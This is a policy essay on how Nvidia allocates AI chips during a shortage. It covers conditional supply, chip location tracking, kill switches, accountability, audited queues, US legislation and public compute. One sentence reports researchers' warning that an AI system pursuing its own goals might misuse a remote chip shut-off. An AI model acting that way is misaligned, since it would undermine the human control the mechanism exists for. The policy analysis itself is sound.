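A chip vendor could write safety conditions into its contracts, much as Nvidia reportedly reserved the right to approve some cloud providers' customers. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer toner cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse them, and other firms refilled the empty cartridges and resold them. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark had used up its patent rights in the cartridges by selling them, so it couldn't use those rights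 against the refillers. It could still have sued the customers who broke their promise. A chip vendor would be in much the same position if a customer resold its chips.

Software gives the vendor more control, because the vendor licenses it instead of selling it, and the chips are of little use without it. Since 2017, the licence for the software that runs Nvidia's gaming cards has barred most uses of the cards in data centres. In 2021, during an earlier shortage, Nvidia went further and programmed some of these cards to recognise a common cryptocurrency mining calculation and run it at about half speed, to keep them away from miners. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on others.

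That case shows that a vendor can restrict how its customers use a chip, at least for a while, without being legally required to. Safety would be much harder to enforce this way, because mining uses a recognisable calculation, while a developer that skips its safety tests trains its models with the same arithmetic as one that runs them.

Nvidia could also withdraw its support. Al Ramiah and colleagues list the loss of updates to firmware, the basic software built into a chip, among the penalties for breaking export rules. The chips would keep running, but any faults and security holes would remain, and the developer would lose the help of Nvidia's engineers. Withholding security fixes from a developer that already fails safety conditions could backfire by making its models easier to steal.

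Nvidia's strongest penalty is probably to withhold later deliveries, which it can do quickly. It reportedly stopped shipments to all of Southeast Asia in the week it reinstated Huang (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). Stopping shipments to a single developer would be harder to enforce, because that developer could look for another buyer to order on its behalf. Even after a complete stop, an established laboratory could keep training models on the chips it already had.

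### Checking where the chips are

Location checks would help a vendor or government find out whether chips had reached someone it had refused. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks for AI chips under export controls. Smugglers may have moved 100,000 chips to China in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025). As drafted, the bill would accept data-centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips as location checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

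The industry disputes whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster supports the bill, and he has neither written evidence nor public confirmation from Nvidia. His account is still plausible, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate where its chips were.

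Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The most important is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act may well be another of the three.

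A chip's location helps enforce safety conditions only if there is also a record of who is supposed to have the chip. If C secretly bought 5,000 chips registered to A and moved them to its own data centre in the same country, checking their location against A's address would reveal the move. But if C rented the chips and left them in A's building, the check would not detect the arrangement.

### Nvidia's case against a kill switch

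A vendor that could turn off a chip remotely would have much more power over its customers than one that could only refuse future orders. Nvidia says it doesn't want this power. David Reber, its chief security officer, set out the company's reasons in August 2025 in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

Reber's main argument was that a kill switch, a built-in way to disable a chip, would be a single weak point that hackers and hostile governments could attack, and that Nvidia's chips are used in hospitals and financial systems as well as for chatbots. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read people's messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it. Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, but Reber replied that the phone's owner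 controls that feature and can choose not to use it. He also argued that kill switches would damage trust in American technology.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so, because Chinese regulators had summoned it a few days earlier to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it sold in China. But Sastry and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to controlling compute, also warn that hackers could misuse a remote shut-off, and add that an AI system pursuing its own goals might too. They think such a mechanism may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

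Under the "offline licensing" that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a chip can perform a fixed number of operations before it needs a new licence, so no one has to send it a shut-off signal. Someone could deliver the new licence on a physical device. If each licence covered 10^21 operations, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use it up in about 29 days. A developer would need three renewals to finish a 90-day training run, and the issuer could refuse one if the developer had broken the safety conditions.

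The paper estimates that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. Its risks would also differ from those of a kill switch. Anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could remove the limits, and if the issuer's own systems failed for long enough, compliant data centres would stop.

Reber's objections don't apply to ordinary refusals. Nvidia could decline to sell a developer its next 50,000 chips without adding anything to the hardware.

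### The objections

Nvidia is poorly placed to judge whether a developer is safe. It trains its own models, so its staff understand the technology, but judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes different skills and access to the developer's test results. Developers would hesitate to show those results to a company that builds competing models.

Nvidia could instead leave this judgement to an independent auditor and refuse to ship chips without the auditor's report, much as a mortgage lender can ask for an electrician's certificate rather than inspect a house's wiring. This would make up for Nvidia's lack of expertise. But somebody would have to decide which auditors are acceptable and what they must test, and if Nvidia did, it would still be setting the safety standard.

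Nvidia's profits are a bigger problem. With a margin of about 75%, it has a strong incentive to accept a weak audit from a large customer, and it has also invested in several of the developers it would be judging. The three-order example shows that this incentive is small in a shortage, when other customers will take the chips, but it would be much larger in a glut. By its August results, Nvidia had committed to buy $279 billion from memory suppliers, according to 艾小智 (2026), in *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了*. If demand fell, it would badly need sales to cover those commitments. A legal duty with large fines could offset that pressure, but a voluntary policy probably wouldn't last.

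Conditions could also entrench the largest developers. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That would add less than half a percent to the roughly $1.4 billion A is paying for 40,000 chips, but 29% to the $17 million a start-up would pay for 500. Large developers would probably also have more say over the conditions, and they would gain directly when a smaller competitor failed to meet them, since the competitor's chips would go to them.

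The vendor could avoid some of this by applying the conditions only to orders big enough for a frontier training run, which would spare the start-up. It could also offer C's chips to smaller developers that met the conditions, instead of dividing them between A and B. But by doing so it would be deciding who ought to build AI, and it could no longer say it was merely enforcing a safety rule.

Finally, a refused customer may go to a rival vendor. If AMD or Google supplied C, Nvidia would have lost a customer without making anyone safer. Customers that met every condition might also buy more from other vendors, in case Nvidia changed its conditions later. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting countries off encourages them to build a separate supply chain, which no one else could control.

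In a shortage, rivals have few chips to spare, so a developer refused by Nvidia would struggle to buy elsewhere, but only until supply recovers. Vendors could agree to refuse the same developers, but they would risk breaking competition law. A law that applied to every vendor would avoid both problems, at least in the countries that adopted it. This is the best argument for having governments set the conditions, and it holds even if Nvidia would have chosen good ones.

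### What Nvidia did when developers asked to slow down

In autumn 2026, chip vendors had an unusual opening to offer conditional supply, because some of their largest customers were asking for limits. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As 艾小智 recounts, Amodei called for outside inspectors at AI companies and for shared limits on dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model crossed one of these limits would have to show evidence that it was safe before going further. Limits on training compute were among the options to discuss. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

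Huang suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks also served as a sales pitch, according to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026). The developers said they wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight but couldn't arrange these by themselves. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, was also scornful. He accused the developers of wanting a cartel exempt from competition law and said they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

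Huang may have been right that a company gains from describing its product as dangerously powerful, but that doesn't make the danger any less real. He had an interest too. 艾小智 argues that a cap on training compute would undermine the demand that Nvidia's purchase commitments depend on. This is probably true over several years, but a cap might hardly affect Nvidia's sales while the shortage lasted, because developers could use any chips they didn't need for training to serve their users.

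There is no sign that Nvidia offered to tie its deliveries to the safety evidence Amodei had in mind, or that AMD or Google did so with their chips. Yet within three months of Amodei's essay, Nvidia had reportedly limited its cloud customers' Chinese business and stopped shipments to a whole region. The US government wanted those restrictions, which were about who might get the chips, but it was not asking Nvidia to withhold chips on safety grounds.

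## Is the vendor's power unaccountable, and who else could hold it?

Nvidia is accountable to the US government for where its chips go, but almost nobody can hold it accountable for the order in which it serves lawful customers. Its largest buyers can take some of their business elsewhere, but a new developer, which has the most to lose from a refusal, can do very little. Auditors, licensed private bodies or governments could take over some of Nvidia's decisions, though a government could also use scarce chips to reward its friends and punish its critics.

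### What accountability requires

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, by the political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005), gives a standard definition of accountability. Under it, an organisation is accountable if somebody else has the right to hold it to a set of standards, judge whether it has met them, and punish it if it hasn't. The judge needs information about what the organisation did and a penalty large enough to matter. Both sides must also accept the standards and the judge as legitimate.

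Accountability is only one kind of limit on power. It works after the fact, so impeaching a president is a form of it, but a presidential veto is not, because it stops a bill before it becomes law. Bargaining isn't accountability either. When two countries negotiate over tariffs, each limits what the other can get, but neither is answering for a broken duty.

Grant and Keohane describe two views of who is entitled to judge those in power. The first gives that right to the people who granted the power. Nvidia's shareholders gave its managers power over the company, but nobody gave Nvidia a say in who builds AI. The second gives it to everyone the decisions affect. Taken literally, that would let everyone who buys gasoline take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. A narrower version covers only those subject to a rule, which for chip allocation would be the developers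 and cloud providers that order chips, including those Nvidia turns away. The wider public also has a stake, but would have to act through its government.

### Rules, reasons and appeals

A company that asks BIS for an export licence gets more procedural protection than a customer that orders chips from Nvidia.

| | Asking BIS for an export licence | Ordering chips from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Federal regulations | Huang's interviews and earnings calls |
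| Notice of a refusal | In writing, with 20 days to respond | No known procedure |
| Reasons | The legal grounds, plus details where security allows | No known duty to give any |
| Appeal | To a senior Commerce Department official | None known |
| Outside review | Congress, and courts within narrow limits | None that covers the queue |

Nvidia's queue falls short of the licensing process on every row of the table, even though that process isn't an especially high standard. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, and the process's protections mostly help Nvidia rather than its foreign customer because the applicant is usually the seller.

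"We allocate fairly" is too vague for a customer to hold Nvidia to, and Nvidia can change an unwritten policy whenever it likes. *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, an essay on internet platforms, makes a similar complaint about Facebook, that it can change its rules at any time and without any process. The 51% limit on Chinese business is even harder to contest because Nvidia's staff passed it on orally. The closest thing to an appeal on record is that a customer that fails the July review can reapply, but it has to accept Nvidia's verdict and fix the problem rather than argue that the verdict was wrong.

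Nvidia's new internal checks concern exports. They include the board committee, the chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). All three officers will report to Huang, who watches allocation closely himself, so they are badly placed to review it. The independent directors on the committee would be better placed to do so if the board extended their remit to allocation.

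Meanwhile Nvidia is collecting more information from neoclouds, which still won't know why their own orders are late. It will ask those outside the United States to use a system called Fleet Intelligence, which lets them verify their chips' identity and location for BIS checks, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor*.

### Who can punish Nvidia?

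Grant and Keohane think that markets and reputation are the main checks on companies operating across borders, and that these checks work best on consumer brands. Campaigners could put pressure on Nike over its contractors' working conditions in the 1990s because shoppers could buy other shoes. Nvidia is famous, but it earns most of its money from a few companies that buy data-centre equipment, and a public boycott would hardly reduce those sales. In a shortage, other buyers will also take any chips that an offended customer gives up.

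Shareholders are unlikely to hold Nvidia accountable. They can replace the board, but as Grant and Keohane point out, they have little reason to object to conduct that benefits the company and harms outsiders. Nvidia's shares had their biggest rally in decades when Huang returned as CEO, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026). Investors were judging his value to them, which has little to do with how fairly he divides chips among customers.

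Courts can enforce a firm promise of delivery, but competition law mostly leaves Nvidia free to choose its customers. Governments can impose the heaviest penalties, but they are using them mainly over China and the Huang scandal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating whether Nvidia misled investors, Newsroom America reports. Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee called him two days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The exception is the Justice Department's competition inquiry, which reportedly covers whether Nvidia gave more chips to customers who bought its other products.

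### Whether the existing checks are enough

The existing checks on Nvidia's power are arguably adequate. Companies don't normally owe an explanation to people they decline to sell to. Nobody has proved that Nvidia moved a customer down the queue out of spite, and investigators with the power to demand documents are already looking into its conduct. Customers can buy from other designers, and Nvidia has its own reasons to avoid a reputation for favouritism. Formal hearings could also slow down a company that has to rearrange deliveries whenever a customer's building runs late. Much of the problem will go away if the shortage ends in a year or two.

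But most of these checks depend on someone noticing unfair treatment, and a deliberate delay looks just like an ordinary one. The threat of leaving protects only customers big enough that losing them would hurt Nvidia.

In *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman (2018) proposes special regulation of private power over goods that meet three conditions, which he calls scale, necessity and vulnerability. His examples include water and internet access. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* explains the worry behind this approach: whoever controls access to an essential good holds "arbitrary, dominating power over the public", even if people trust them to behave well.

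Chips easily pass the test of scale, since a rival would need years and billions of dollars to match Nvidia's output. Necessity is less clear, because a frontier developer needs accelerators but not necessarily Nvidia's. Vulnerability depends on the customer. Google could manage without Nvidia, but a start-up with no chips and no history of buying them probably couldn't during a shortage. The existing checks are therefore probably adequate for the largest developers but offer a newcomer almost no protection.

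Rahman proposes public oversight, "firewalls" and public options, meaning publicly run alternatives to the private service. Rahman's *The New Utilities* (2018) lists public obligations, such as a duty to serve, instead of oversight. A firewall would be the easiest remedy to try with Nvidia. The staff who schedule deliveries would have no contact with those who invest in customers or train Nvidia's own models, and wouldn't know which customers the company partly owned. The chief executive would still oversee both groups, so the board would have to bar him from changing individual delivery dates, or at least make him record his reasons.

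### A published queue and an outside auditor

American electricity grids show what a published queue could look like. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered owners of power lines to carry other companies' electricity on the same terms as their own. It also made them publish their available capacity and separate the staff who ran the lines from those who sold power. Companies that want to connect a new power station join a public queue. In 2023 the commission replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", because speculative projects were clogging the queue.

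Nvidia's policy is also to serve orders by date but pass over customers who aren't ready. Unlike Nvidia, the commission defined readiness in writing. A project has to show control of its site and put down deposits, and it pays a penalty if it drops out late. A developer that thinks the grid owner has cheated can complain to the commission.

Suppose a start-up orders 5,000 chips in March and a hyperscaler orders 90,000 in May, but the hyperscaler's chips arrive first. If Nvidia published its allocation policy, the start-up could see which test it had failed. An outside auditor would check whether Nvidia had recorded the failure before it moved the delivery, and whether the hyperscaler had passed. One proposal described earlier would accredit auditors to check chip exports, and they could do this work too.

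Publishing every order would expose developers' plans to their rivals, so the auditor would have to see the details while everyone else saw only waiting times by size of customer. Who pays the auditor matters more. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from it, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. An audited chip queue would need a similar body to inspect its auditor. Even then, an audit would show only that Nvidia had followed its own rules, and rules that reward early, very large orders would still favour hyperscalers. Auditing the queue would not shorten it either. Power stations also queue to connect to American grids, which often takes years, and most projects drop out before they are connected.

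### Licensed private bodies

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private organisations do much of the work of regulation, with a government authorising and overseeing them. AI developers could volunteer for certification by one of these organisations. Developers that met the organisation's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. Several organisations would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

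Ball thinks an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. He would also regulate companies rather than individual models, because models now change almost weekly and a rule written for one soon goes out of date. His proposal covers developers of AI software, not chip vendors, but it could be relevant to chip allocation in two ways.

A vendor could accept these certificates as proof of safety under conditional supply. But Ball's scheme would then no longer be voluntary for developers that couldn't get chips without joining.

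Alternatively, a licensed body could supervise the vendor's queue. It could hold order information from several vendors and spot duplicate orders because, as Ball points out, a third party can help companies share information without breaking competition law. But Nvidia would want something in return. Protection from claims over misuse is worth less to a chip seller than to an AI developer, because people harmed by an AI system are more likely to sue whoever built or used it. Nvidia would probably prefer protection from competition claims, which Congress would be foolish to grant while the Justice Department is investigating the company.

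The main objection to competing private bodies is that they may compete by being lenient. Bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that failed in 2008. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", and a government could withdraw a body's authority. But the government would probably notice the problem only after a certified company had caused harm.

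### American buyers first

Congress has considered putting American buyers ahead of some foreign ones. In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025). In November, three senators from each party backed a separate version, the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025). A company seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern" would have to certify that Americans had priority in buying them. About two dozen countries, including China, are in this category.

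The amendment gave American buyers 15 days to claim the chips before the seller could export them, MeriTalk reports. It also required the seller to have no backlog of American orders, according to *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In a shortage, the backlog condition would matter far more than the 15 days, because Nvidia probably couldn't certify that it had no backlog, and the bill would work as an export ban.

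ExecutiveGov notes an exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The separate bill would also exempt some exports by "trusted United States persons" that meet ownership and security conditions, according to BillTrack50. That would suit the hyperscalers, which ship chips to their own data centres abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill.

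The Senate passed its defence bill, including the amendment, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the count doesn't show that 77 of them wanted this provision. The House version and the final law in December both left the amendment out. BillTrack50 lists no action on the separate bill after its referral to the Senate Banking Committee. The January 2026 export rule includes a weaker form of the idea, requiring the seller to certify that American supply is adequate. None of the chip measures in the current Congress that Marketplace describes would rank buyers.

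Nvidia said in 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. The company has since told investors that it couldn't meet demand, which makes this harder to believe. If two chips need the same factory capacity, selling one to China means one fewer for an American customer who is waiting.

Other critics focus on foreign sales. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the bill would weaken the world market for American chips. That seems plausible, since a foreign buyer who might lose an agreed order to an American has good reason to look for another supplier. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objects that the bill would revive parts of the January 2025 rule on chip quotas and cover even older AI processors. Supporters such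 as MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, think the risk to American AI developers is greater, and compare advanced chips to a jet engine for the industry.

The bill would do little about Nvidia's power to decide which American developers get chips first. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips and wants to send 20,000 to China. A start-up could claim 5,000 of those 20,000, but so could Microsoft, and the start-up would gain no priority over Microsoft for the other 80,000.

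### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, comes closest to letting the US government decide who gets chips first. The government can give an order a priority rating, which requires the supplier to fill it before unrated orders. The president can also allocate materials directly. To control how a product is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. The main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

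Direct allocation has been rare since the Cold War, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and gloves to keep them for American hospitals.

Under the Defense Production Act, the president could order Nvidia to set aside 5% of each quarter's output for developers that had never trained a frontier model. In a quarter with 100,000 chips, that would be 5,000, enough to fill the start-up's entire order, while other buyers would lose only a twentieth of their supply. The hard part would be explaining why a start-up's chatbot matters to national defence, though presidents have read that phrase broadly. Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, used the act to make developers report their safety tests.

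The act's breadth is also the main objection to it, because it leaves officials free to favour almost anyone. The act protects a supplier from liability for complying, so a customer whose order was delayed as a result couldn't recover its losses from Nvidia. The customer would have to challenge the government, and judges tend to defer to presidents on defence.

### Public computing power

A government could instead buy chips and lend them to people whom cloud providers can't or won't serve. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and companies. The task force that designed the full version estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. European governments share supercomputers that start-ups can use, and in 2025 the European Commission announced plans for larger sites with about 100,000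 advanced chips each.

Most of the existing machines are too small for frontier training and are much more useful for academic experiments and safety research. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, UK, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with roughly the speed of an H100. The 10^26-operation run from the earlier example would occupy all of them for about 530 days. A European site with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in about a month if one user had the whole machine.

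Public computing power would give newcomers an alternative if Nvidia refused to sell to them, but during a shortage the government would be buying chips that would otherwise go to other customers, not adding to the world's supply. Nvidia also gave the American pilot program $30 million worth of computing and software, which was generous but makes the program less independent of Nvidia. Officials would also have to choose who could use the computing power. Research agencies make such choices reasonably well by asking other scientists to judge proposals, but few scientists could assess a commercial training run without having a stake in a competitor.

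### When governments use the same power

The US government's recent conduct is a good reason to hesitate before giving it more control over chips. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation setting out the payment. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 in China in return for a 25% share. In January 2026, the government arranged to collect that share through a tariff on chips passing through the United States.

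Giving the government 15% of the revenue from a chip sale doesn't make the chips less useful to a foreign army, so security can't justify the payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. One can defend the deals as a way for the public to share in profits that depended on government permission, but an official who can trade a licence for money can also trade it for political support.

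The government has also used its power as a buyer against a frontier developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused these restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence work. Officials had also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it.

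The courts have split over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the same officials had controlled the chip queue, they could have put Anthropic's orders last and blamed the delay on the shortage.

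Nvidia might not resist a government, either. Its chair said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, but days later it reinstated him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump may have exaggerated his part, and the board says it acted in the company's interests. Influence also runs the other way. In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften chip-export limits in the new defence bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). If Nvidia and the government are this close, moving control of the queue from one to the other might change less than either side of the debate expects.

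Still, Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and make it defend its reasons in public. A developer that Nvidia punished for its opinions would have no constitutional claim, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. A state can do more damage with control over chips than a company can, but the people it harms also have more ways to challenge it.

The risk of abuse depends heavily on how much choice a rule leaves to officials. Officials would have few chances to help a friend or hurt a critic under a law that reserved 5% of chips for any newcomer meeting published conditions and divided them by lottery if too many applied. They would have a new chance with every order if they held a general power to allocate chips in the national interest.
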